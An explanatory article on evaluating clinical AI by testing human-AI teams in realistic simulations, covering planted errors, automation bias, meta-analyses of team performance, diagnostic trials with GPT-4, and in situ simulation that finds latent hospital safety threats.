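# Testing human-AI teams in realistic simulations instead of testing models alone

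## What a human-AI team test is and where it comes from

A human-AI team test is an experiment in which one or more people carry out a realistic task with help from one or more AI systems, and the experimenters judge what this team achieves together. In a model-only test, such as a benchmark, evaluators score answers the AI gives alone. Team tests exist because a good model can still leave its users no better off if they follow its errors, overlook problems it failed to flag, or reject correct advice. The method comes mostly from hospitals, which stage emergencies with mannequins and actors to train staff and find hazards. Hospitals took much of it from aviation.

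In one such test, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), an intensive care doctor treated a mannequin in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The notes described a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, who also had infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctor had a paper chart and a working monitor, and a member of the research team played the nurse from a script. The doctor examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, which was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. The researchers had written all the AI's recommendations themselves and had deliberately made this one dangerous for the patient. They told the doctors that the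 system had done well on past patients' data but had not yet been evaluated prospectively. A wrong output that experimenters insert on purpose to see how people respond is called a planted error.

Evaluators who tested the same AI alone would give it patients' data, compare its doses with a reference and calculate an error rate. They would not know whether any patient would have received the wrong doses. Festor and colleagues recorded the doctor's doses before and after the recommendation, the doctor's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, and any request for a senior opinion. They also asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically, and used eye-tracking glasses to record where the doctor looked. Researchers can use this record to tell whether a doctor rejected the advice outright, moved halfway towards it or called for help.

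Because the researchers wrote the error in the staged scene, the scene can't show how often a real AI would make it. In an invented example, one model recommends a dangerous dose for 2% of patients and doctors let half of those doses through, so 1% of patients receive one. A second model recommends a dangerous dose for 4% of patients, but its errors are so conspicuous that doctors let only a tenth through, so 0.4% of patients receive one. The second model is therefore safer in use, at least for dangerous doses, despite its higher error rate. This calculation requires both the model's error rate and a record of how users respond to errors, and it works only if the planted errors resemble the model's own.

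Medical device regulators have accepted the idea of assessing human-AI teams. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten guiding principles. The seventh calls for assessing the human-AI team "rather than just the device in isolation" and lists overreliance among the things to consider. American, British and Canadian regulators had presented practically identical principles in 2021, according to Al-Faruque and Mezher's *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (2025). The principles don't specify how to run such an assessment or how realistic it should be.

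### Errors at the screen and faults behind it

Some researchers use the word "team" more narrowly. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) adopts a definition that requires an AI with some self-governance over its decisions, adaptability or communication. A screen that only displays a dose would hardly qualify. The wider meaning is more useful for testing, because a passive display can mislead a doctor as much as an active agent can.

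Overreliance means following wrong AI advice when one would or could have done better without it. Underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. If a doctor had already chosen a dangerous dose before seeing the AI recommend the same one, the AI did not cause the error. Asking for a dose both before and after the recommendation lets researchers distinguish these errors from ones the AI caused.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues also include failing to look for contrary evidence after accepting the AI's answer as correct. Experimenters infer the bias from people's errors. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on simulated flight tasks and written scenarios, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two kinds of error.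 A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice without checking it or despite other evidence. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Omission errors are easy to overlook because the AI gave no bad advice. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgement in nursing, describes a novice who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, treats trust in the AI's silence as a separate mechanism from trust in its recommendations. Experimenters who plant only wrong recommendations will therefore miss errors caused by trust in silence.

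An override is a user's decision to reject, stop or change what the AI recommends, whether or not the AI was right. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The number of overrides means little unless we also know which ones were correct.

| What the AI does | The user goes along with it | The user decides otherwise |
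|---|---|---|
| Gives right advice | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance (a mistaken override) |
| Gives wrong advice | Commission error; overreliance if the user would or could have done better alone | Correct override |
| Gives no warning of a real problem | Omission error | The user catches the problem unaided |

All these terms describe the person at the screen, but harm often has earlier causes. Safety researchers still use the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, defined active failures (other writers say active errors) as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or system. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and may lie dormant for years. In an example from AHRQ PSNet's *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, an entry in a US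 government glossary, a nurse misprograms an infusion pump, which is an active failure. The latent condition is the hospital's decision to stock several different types of pump, which makes such slips more likely. In simulation work, a fault of this second kind is usually called a latent safety threat, meaning something hidden in equipment, layout, procedure or organisation that can contribute to harm when other things go wrong.

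Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer, such as alarms, staff or procedures, has holes that open, close and shift, and harm usually follows only when holes in many layers line up. Researchers plant an error to create a hole in one layer and see whether the next layer catches the error.

The distinction also changes how to interpret a user's mistake. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who, after dozens of false sepsis alerts in a few weeks, dismisses new ones by reflex. If one of the new alerts is true, dismissing it is an active failure and a case of underreliance. But Reason listed untrustworthy alarms among the lasting weaknesses that latent conditions create, and whoever set the alert's threshold made that mistake likely. Retraining the nurse would not change the threshold. Reason's distinction is useful in practice because people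 can find and repair a latent condition before anyone is harmed, even though the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

### From written cases to the real ward

Simulation can be done without a mannequin. *The Future Vision of Simulation in Healthcare* (Gaba, 2007) calls it "a technique, not a technology" and includes "what if" discussions and actors playing patients among its forms. Simulations that test an AI with its users range roughly from exercises on paper to exercises on a hospital ward.

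In a written-case study (also called a vignette study), participants judge case descriptions on paper or screen. Everyone reads the same words, and researchers can recruit over the internet, so samples can be large. But someone has already picked out the relevant facts, and participants say what they would do instead of doing it. In a screen-based consultation, an actor or a program plays a patient who answers questions, and the user has to decide what to ask and what to pass on to the AI.

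A mannequin suite adds a body to examine, alarms and colleagues who interrupt. In the Imperial suite, the scripted nurse could argue with the doctor about the AI's advice, which is hard to stage on paper. Such a suite can support high-fidelity simulation, which reproduces the setting, equipment, people and pressures of real work closely enough that people behave realistically.

In situ simulation runs the scenario in the real workplace, with its own staff and equipment. A team is unlikely to discover anywhere else that the AI's screen faces away from the bed, for example, or that its alerts go to a phone nobody carries at night. Gaba noted that clinical space is seldom available and that the exercise may distract staff from real patients, while a dedicated centre gives more control and fuller recordings.

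Researchers use simulations instead of observing real care partly because deliberately giving clinicians dangerous advice while they treat a real patient would be unacceptable. Nagendran and colleagues also argue that features of real hospitals, such as changing patients and several colleagues who all have a say, make it nearly impossible to give every participant the same experience, so a study there would need prohibitively large samples.

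Tests in this range, from paper to the ward, vary separately in at least three kinds of realism. Physical realism concerns the room, the equipment and the patient. Task realism concerns whether participants make the decisions they make at work, with the same information and choices. Realism of pressure concerns hurry, interruption and competing demands.

A simulation can have a realistic task without realistic surroundings, or the reverse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms beside suggestions that were sometimes wrong by design. There was no mannequin or ward, but the task was close to the real one because reading images is a radiologist's daily work. The Imperial suite had the bed, the monitor and the alarms, but its task was less realistic. Festor and colleagues acknowledge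 that intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose. The doctors in the suite also had no deadline and no other patients waiting.

When a scenario includes an AI, the realism of the AI also matters. Shaikh and Eppich argue that a simulated AI should match real clinical systems in its response delay, how it expresses uncertainty and how it fails. If the simulated AI is instant, polished and always cooperative, participants may trust or suspect it more than they would the real product.

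### From the flight simulator to an AI at the bedside

The Link Trainer, an early flight simulator, helped to train thousands of pilots during the Second World War, according to *Trends and Innovations of Simulation for Twenty First Century Medical Education*. Medicine already had models of the body by then. Hartford Hospital was using a full-size one, "Ms. Chase", for nursing practice in 1911. In 1966 Stephen Abrahamson and Judson Denson introduced a computer-controlled mannequin that blinked, breathed, had a pulse and reacted to drugs, according to *The Growing Need for Web-Based Simulation in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*.

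The main thing medicine took from aviation was a way of training crews. Airlines had developed crew resource management, simulator training in which a crew practises working together as well as flying. *Impact and Implementation of Simulation-Based Training for Safety* traces how anaesthetists adapted it. In 1987 David Gaba built a realistic anaesthesia simulator at Stanford, mainly for this kind of training. At about the same time, a group at the University of Florida built another, with hidden sensors on the anaesthesia machine that recorded what users did. *Improving Patient Safety through Simulation Training in Anesthesiology* describes both simulators and notes that instructors used the recordings for feedback. Researchers can use the same kind of recording in experiments.

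Simulation then moved from testing people to testing systems. In his article, first published in 2004, Gaba listed research on patient care protocols and equipment usability among the purposes of simulation. By then, designers had already used simulation to test equipment on sale, and he thought regulators might one day require such tests before approving new devices. Simulation has since become a recognised way to look for latent safety threats, and the Society for Simulation in Healthcare now publishes guidance on this use.

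Putting an AI into the scenario is the newest step and still not the usual practice. Shaikh and Eppich observe that much of healthcare simulation uses AI as a tool for generating cases or analysing performance, rather than as part of the scenario, making recommendations to the team. The Imperial simulation, where the AI's recommended dose appeared on a screen, is an example of the less common use.

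### Training staff, testing a workplace, testing an AI with its users

The same room, mannequin and script can serve three purposes that people often confuse. One is training, which aims to improve how the participants perform, so instructors may pause the scenario, give hints or repeat it until the team gets it right. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, report that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. They propose similar training for clinicians, with scenarios in which the AI fails, so that staff learn when to trust it and when to override it.

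A workplace test uses its participants to find problems in the workplace. If a nurse cannot find the defibrillator, the useful finding is about where the defibrillator is kept. The test produces a list of hazards, with someone responsible for each. *Latent Safety Threats*, a position statement of the Society for Simulation in Healthcare by Washock, Nimmo and colleagues, recommends that hospitals categorise and report the threats they find, then use simulation again to check that a repair has worked.

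A human-AI team test is an experiment on an AI and its users working together. It measures rates, such as how often users followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. For these rates to be meaningful, participants must face comparable scenarios and not be coached during the test. They should also resemble the people who will use the product. Rates from enthusiasts, or from people who have just taken a course on AI errors, will not apply to staff on an ordinary night shift.

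Workplace tests and tests of an AI with its users belong together, because a new AI enters a workplace that already has its own faults. How often people miss warnings, for example, may depend on where the screen hangs. Training is harder to fit into the same session. If an instructor stops after the first planted error to explain it, the participants benefit, but from then on they respond as people who have just been warned. Festor and colleagues kept testing and training separate by waiting until the experiment was over to tell the doctors that no AI had produced the recommendations.

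## Deciding when testing the model alone is not enough

Suppose an AI gets 5% of cases wrong, and a person working alone would get 20% of those cases wrong too. If the person works out each case independently, and the pair always settles on the right answer when they disagree, the pair gets 1% of all cases wrong (20% of 5%). If the person instead sees the AI's answer first, and this raises their error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong from 20% to 60%, the pair gets 3% of all cases wrong. Testing the AI and the person separately would produce the same scores in both situations.

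In general:

uncaught error rate = P(AI is wrong) × P(person fails, given that the AI is wrong)

A model-only test measures only the first factor, and the second can matter more, as in the earlier example of two models that recommend dangerous doses.

The person's own test score can supply the second factor only if the person and the AI make their mistakes independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses separate scores in this way for laboratory hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, both miss 20% × 30%, or 6%. Radpour is criticizing a benchmark whose makers call models unsafe if they identify fewer than 70% of hazards, and a mediocre second checker can indeed still help. But if the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the pair misses 20%. If the researcher stops looking because the AI is checking, the pair misses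 30%. All three results are compatible with the same two separate scores. Radpour accepts that errors are most dangerous when they become correlated, for example when people defer uncritically to the AI.

The formula also leaves out the harm people do by overriding right answers. Suppose the person who misses 60% of the AI's errors also replaces 4% of its right answers with wrong ones. That adds 3.8 percentage points (4% of 95%) and brings the team's total error rate to 6.8%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. The team does worse even though the person catches 40% of the AI's errors. To break even in this example, the person could spoil no more than about 2% of the AI's right answers.

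### How teams score against people and AI alone

Human-AI teams often perform worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A vendor can therefore truthfully say that an AI improves its users' work even when the AI would do better without them.

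The results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than their better member by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing, they did better by 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes this gain was not statistically significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. The team outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI scored 73% both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Testing the AI alone would not have shown that the team was less accurate than the AI on the reviews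 and more accurate on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular product, because results varied enormously between experiments and came mostly from older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. They fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, but only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of this research whether the person added anything. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

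*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of the 2024 result. It re-analyses all 74 papers behind that result and attributes it to experimental designs that paid too little attention to human learning. If that is right, a test in which users are new to the AI may underrate a team that would improve with practice.

The pattern is similar in healthcare, where Peng Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of human-AI teams. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026), they found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams outperformed both the clinician and the AI less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. For language models in particular, *Human–large language model collaboration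 in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians with AI did not always outperform the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured what happened to patients.

### Two trials with the same cases

The best-known medical example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), though it is now dated because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone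 scored 92%.

That last comparison slightly favored the model, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while five of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used a language model before. But hospitals often introduce new products under similar conditions, when the developers have refined the product and some of the doctors have no experience with anything like it.

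*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that used the same cases and scoring, but with a long prompt that made GPT-4 a more structured partner. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians in the analysis averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% with conventional sources only. The AI alone had a median of 89.5%, close to the 92% in the earlier trial. The AI's score on its own was therefore nearly the same in both trials, while the benefit to clinicians rose from 2 points to between 7 and 10.

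Everett and colleagues credit how clinicians worked with the AI rather than a better model. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing two separate trials, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test in real clinics. The AI also made some answers worse. Among clinicians who answered first and then consulted it, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an experiment with 46 physicians, reports similarly mixed results.

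A model-only test would also miss any influence the user's opinion has on the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, but when the clinician went first, the AI could see the clinician's answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the user's opinion influences the AI's answer, the first factor in the formula also depends on the user.

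### When users decide what to tell the AI

This problem is more serious with chatbots for the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

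| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The models' advantage disappeared in two steps. First, they mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, down from 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out needed information. In two other conversations, users sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. One reply advised lying down in a dark room, and the other correctly advised emergency care. Second, users failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned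 an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were right, little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

For a product like this, a model-only test measures how often the AI is wrong about a complete description written by doctors. Users don't write such descriptions, so the test doesn't properly measure even the first factor.

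Bean and colleagues also tried two substitutes for human participants. One was a set of medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. The other was a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to people's scores. The experiment was limited in that its participants weren't ill or frightened and its models date from 2024. Newer models would probably score higher alone, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether their users would do better too.

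### How a more accurate model can be a worse partner

If team results merely lagged behind model scores, an evaluator could still use model-only tests to choose between models. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, show why even this can fail. In their mathematical model, a user looks at the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem unaided. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs β. Solving the problem costs λ in effort, and a user who does so is right with probability a. A rational user who trusts the stated confidence will accept the recommendation if that confidence is at least

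a − λ / (1 + β)

The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 75% if a correct answer earns one point, a mistake loses one point, and a user who solves the task alone is always right but loses half a point for the effort. Below that threshold, the AI's accuracy makes no difference because the user ignores its answer.

A less accurate model can be the better partner if it saves the user more work. In an invented example with 100 cases, the user accepts the model's answer when its confidence is high and solves the other cases alone. An accepted answer earns one point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, and each case the user solves earns half a point. Model A has high confidence on 40 cases and gets all of them right. It gets 44 of the other 60 right, so its accuracy is 84%. Model B has high confidence on 70 cases and gets 65 of them right. It gets 15 of the other 30 right, so its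 accuracy is 80%. The user scores 70 points with A (40 from accepted answers and 30 from solving cases) and 75 with B (60 and 15).

But B's users also act on five wrong answers, and A's users on none. If the penalty for a mistake is two points instead of one, the models tie, and if it is larger, A scores higher. Where mistakes are very harmful, as they often are in medicine, this argument for a less accurate model is much weaker.

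The computer experiments that Bansal and colleagues ran are also weaker evidence than their conclusion suggests. They trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected score instead of accuracy. This worked on an artificial dataset, where one type of classifier lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy while the team's realised score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the realised score fell every time, even where the expected score rose. No people took part, since the "user" was a formula. The result proves that the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

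*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which workers could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time at first, or pay to get the correct answer. The researchers then replaced Marvin with a more accurate version. When the update introduced errors on cases Marvin had previously got right, the team's performance fell, presumably because workers had learned where they could rely on the old version. The results of a team test on one version may therefore not hold for the next, even if the next is more accurate.

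In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument for testing teams. They think benchmarks steer research, so comparing AI alone with people alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers and gives them little reason to work on skills that matter to a human partner, such as asking clarifying questions or admitting uncertainty. They also point out that tests of whether an AI could help someone build a weapon already treat the person and the AI as a team, because testing the AI alone would underestimate the danger.

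For the reasons above, Bansal's paper does not prove that people struggle to work with very accurate but complex models, although Kulveit and colleagues cite it as empirical proof. Their economic argument is also separate from the safety argument, since someone who is happy for AI to replace doctors still needs to know what happens while doctors are using it.

### Why not remove the person?

One objection to testing the pair is that if the AI alone outperforms the team, the person should be taken out. The meta-analyses give real support to this objection, and it gets stronger as models improve. The person in the earlier example catches 40% of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of cases, those catches rescue 2% of all cases, so the team beats the AI alone only if the person spoils fewer than about 2 in 100 right answers. If the AI is wrong on 1%, the catches rescue only 0.4%, and the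 limit drops to about 4 in 1,000, which few people are disciplined enough to stay under.

As models improve, people are also less likely to know something the AI does not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model had outperformed both the model and people alone. They suggest that some of the gain on factual questions may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy helps less as models learn more subjects. In one of their own experiments, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

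Still, nobody can know that the AI alone outperforms the team without testing the team. If it does, a better way of working together may help, as the second GPT-4 trial suggests. One option is to divide the work so that the AI does only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better in experiments with some division of labour, though they warn that these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

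The law often requires a person to stay involved. *Beyond autonomy*, an article on AI in medicine, describes a system that outperforms doctors in tests but cannot take clinical responsibility. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Such rules mean that a person will work with the AI, which is a good reason to test them together, but the person may not improve the results. A hospital that keeps a doctor only to satisfy a rule could end up with the 6.8% error rate from the first example instead of 5%.

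Rare failures are a better reason to keep a person involved. Suppose a model makes a catastrophic mistake once in 1,000 cases. A test of 300 cases has about a 74% chance of containing no such mistake, and evaluators would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one. A person who reliably caught these mistakes might be worth having even if they lowered the average score slightly. But someone who has just watched an AI get hundreds of cases right may be bad at noticing the one it gets wrong. Experimenters can measure how often people catch these rare errors by planting them in the test cases.

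An AI that outperforms people in a test may lose that lead when conditions change or cases are unfamiliar. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation and found that none kept the performance it had shown in validation. The decline had more to do with changes in working practices, such as missing or late data, than with changes in the patients. It is uncertain whether a person would make up the difference. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Han Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on unfamiliar examples. But in a study of group diagnosis, described in ICT&health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process*, people often got the diagnosis right when AI failed, and groups that combined several people with several AI models were the most reliable. Pooling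 many diagnoses differs, however, from showing one doctor one AI's answer. The present evidence is too mixed to assume that a person will help on unfamiliar cases, so this should be tested.

### When a model-only test is enough

Team tests are slow and expensive, and many decisions don't need them. A model-only test is enough in these situations:

- The model has already failed. If it does badly on complete, well-described cases, there is rarely any point in recruiting users to see whether they can rescue it. Kulveit and colleagues would likewise keep cheap solo benchmarks for early screening and save tests with real participants for systems close to deployment.
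- The AI's error rate would be acceptable even if users caught nothing. The uncaught error rate can't be higher than the AI's own error rate, so the second factor no longer matters. This holds only if the test uses the kind of input that real users provide, and if overriding a right answer does little harm.
- Nobody reviews the output or has to step in. This is less common than it sounds. Kulveit and colleagues note that self-driving cars need thorough testing on their own, but that they also share the road with human drivers and have operators who monitor the fleet.
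- A reliable automatic check catches the errors that matter. For example, a program can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof whether or not its reader is paying attention.
- A recent team test already covers the same task, users and screen, and the new version makes no new kinds of error. A higher overall score doesn't establish this. The evaluator has to compare the two versions case by case.

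A team test is most clearly necessary when the safety case says that a person will check the AI's work, because testing the model alone doesn't measure how well the person does this. It is also necessary when users decide what information the AI receives, or when the developer claims that the product makes its users better at their jobs. Besides the team, the test should include people working alone, so that evaluators can tell whether the AI helped, and the AI working alone, so that they can tell whether the people helped.

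## Finding hidden hazards and teamwork failures in a clinical simulation

Comparing a team with its members working alone shows whether the team does better, but not which faults in the workplace contributed to its errors. Hospitals look for such faults with in situ simulation, usually by staging an emergency for their own staff to handle. *Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that staged 74 cardiac arrests over two years in a New York hospital, in places ranging from the emergency department to the lobby.

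### From mock emergency to repair

Cardiac arrest suits simulation because delays are dangerous and many wards rarely see one. Bentley and colleagues worked with staff at each location to write a scenario, tried it out, and noted the problems they expected. For example, staff on the locked psychiatric ward would have to let the arrest team in, and the lobby had no stretcher or resuscitation equipment. Other programmes take their scenarios from incident reports and reviews of deaths.

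The organisers then decide whether to warn staff. In New York, staff learned from monthly emails that simulations would happen, but not when or where, so the arrest team responded as if to a real patient. Surprise matters because some hazards arise in the first minutes, when people have to find the room and work out who is in charge. NetworkZ, a national programme in New Zealand, runs half-day courses with three simulations each. The courses leave more time for discussion, but participants know that an emergency is coming.

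An in situ exercise can distract staff from real patients, so Bentley and colleagues agreed "no-go" criteria with the heads of each unit, and cancelled, moved or postponed the exercise when these applied. They kept the exercise short, usually 5 to 15 minutes, followed by 10 to 30 minutes of discussion. In a children's emergency department, Patterson, Geis and colleagues (*In situ simulation*) limited the exercise and the discussion to 10 minutes each.

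At least three facilitators attended each New York simulation. One or two led the debriefing afterwards while another took notes, and a mounted tablet recorded everything. The debriefing followed a script called PEARLS (Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation), which moves from participants' reactions to what went well or badly and then to the main lessons. The facilitators also told participants that they were testing the system and the team rather than individuals, since people who expect blame are unlikely to admit that they couldn't work the defibrillator.

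Participants can often explain delays that observers notice but can't explain. In one simulation on a labour ward, the team gave good chest compressions but couldn't quickly find a scalpel for an emergency caesarean. The hospital had no standard place for scalpels outside the operating theatre, and nobody on the team had ever needed one in a hurry.

Two reviewers then sorted the threats into four categories: 41 under resources and systems (such as nobody taking the lead), 36 under technical skills, 21 under equipment and 8 under medication. The skills category fits awkwardly with Reason's distinction between active failures and latent conditions, because poor chest compressions are an active failure and the latent condition is the lack of practice behind them.

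Each problem's category determined who had to act on it. For example, equipment problems went to nurse managers and the supply department, and skill gaps went to the heads of training. The organisers emailed participants about the fixes, partly so that staff would think the next simulation was worth their time.

The last step is to run the scenario again, because a fix may not work in practice. A children's intensive care unit in London wrote a new protocol for catastrophic blood loss after a simulation exposed problems with the old one. When the unit repeated the simulation, staff didn't know the new protocol well and failed to order all the blood products. The unit changed its mandatory training and revised the protocol further before the rest of the organisation adopted it.

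### Working one threat through a hazard matrix

In one of the New York simulations, a doctor treating an adult asked for the kit used to drill a needle into bone, a fast way to give drugs when a vein is hard to reach. A nurse fetched the kit quickly, but it contained only children's needles. The doctor and nurse had done nothing wrong, but someone had stocked the kit incorrectly, and the hospital had no second check to catch the mistake.

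To decide which threats to tackle first, Bentley and colleagues rated each from 1 to 4 for frequency and from 1 to 4 for severity, then multiplied:

hazard score = frequency × severity

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequency 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Frequency 2** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Frequency 3** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Frequency 4** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

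They rated the wrong needles as high risk, meaning a score above 8, but didn't report the severity and frequency ratings behind the score. The score would be 12, for example, if the raters chose 4 for severity, because a patient who can't get drugs may die, and 3 for frequency, because the same people stock the other kits.

Only four of the sixteen combinations of ratings score above 8, and all four require at least a 3 on both scales. A fault that would probably kill a patient but seldom occurs can therefore never count as high risk. If the raters had given the needles a 2 for frequency, the score would have been 8 and the fault would have dropped out of the high-risk group. Frequency is the harder rating to get right, because there is no record of how often a previously unnoticed fault has occurred. Bentley and colleagues combined how often a threat appeared in the simulations with local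 doctors' experience, which is sensible but still partly a guess. The raters also agreed on each score through discussion, so we don't know how much independent raters would have differed.

These weaknesses mattered little in New York, because the organisers acted on every threat and used the scores only to decide which to address first. Fifteen threats scored above 8. The organisers considered four imminent and dealt with them straight after the debriefing: wires on the floor, an airway cart without breathing tubes, a missing bag mask and a crash cart without defibrillator pads. Someone had signed a stocking list that included the missing tubes.

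The organisers also had the needle kit restocked at once. Later that day a real patient on the same unit had a cardiac arrest, and staff used the kit to save the patient's life. The hospital then began auditing all such kits, since others might have had the same fault.

Some hospitals combine simulation with failure mode and effect analysis. Staff map a process step by step and ask how each step could fail, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice in time. They can then multiply ratings for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection to get a "risk priority number". The analysis helps organisers decide which steps to stress in a scenario. The simulation then tests the staff's assumptions and may reveal failures they didn't think of.

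The detection rating can change which hazards take priority. In an invented example, a missing needle kit and a kit with the wrong needles both get 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood. A daily check would easily reveal the missing kit, so it gets 1 for detection, and multiplying the three ratings gives a score of 12. Nobody would find the wrong needles until they opened the kit in an emergency, so that fault gets 4 for detection and a score of 48. An AI that silently stops sending alerts would also get a high detection rating. The analysis takes up staff time, and critics doubt that the evidence for it justifies the effort.

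### Why one programme finds twenty-six times as many threats as another

The number of threats found per simulation varies widely. The London children's unit found 44 in 201 courses over seven years. Mastoras, Poulin and colleagues recorded 196 threats in 58 cases in a Canadian emergency department and judged 110 of them actionable (*Stress Testing the Resuscitation Room*). AHRQ PSNet's *Learning from latent safety threats identified during simulation to improve patient safety* summarises a programme that classified 1,318 threats from 232 simulations. The New Zealand figures come from *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025).

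| Programme | Simulations | Threats | Threats per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care, London | 201 | 44 | 0.2 |
| Cardiac arrests, New York (Bentley and colleagues) | 74 | 106 | 1.4 |
| Emergency department, Canada (Mastoras and colleagues) | 58 | 196 | 3.4 |
| NetworkZ, New Zealand (Weller and colleagues) | about 200 | 885 | 4.4 |
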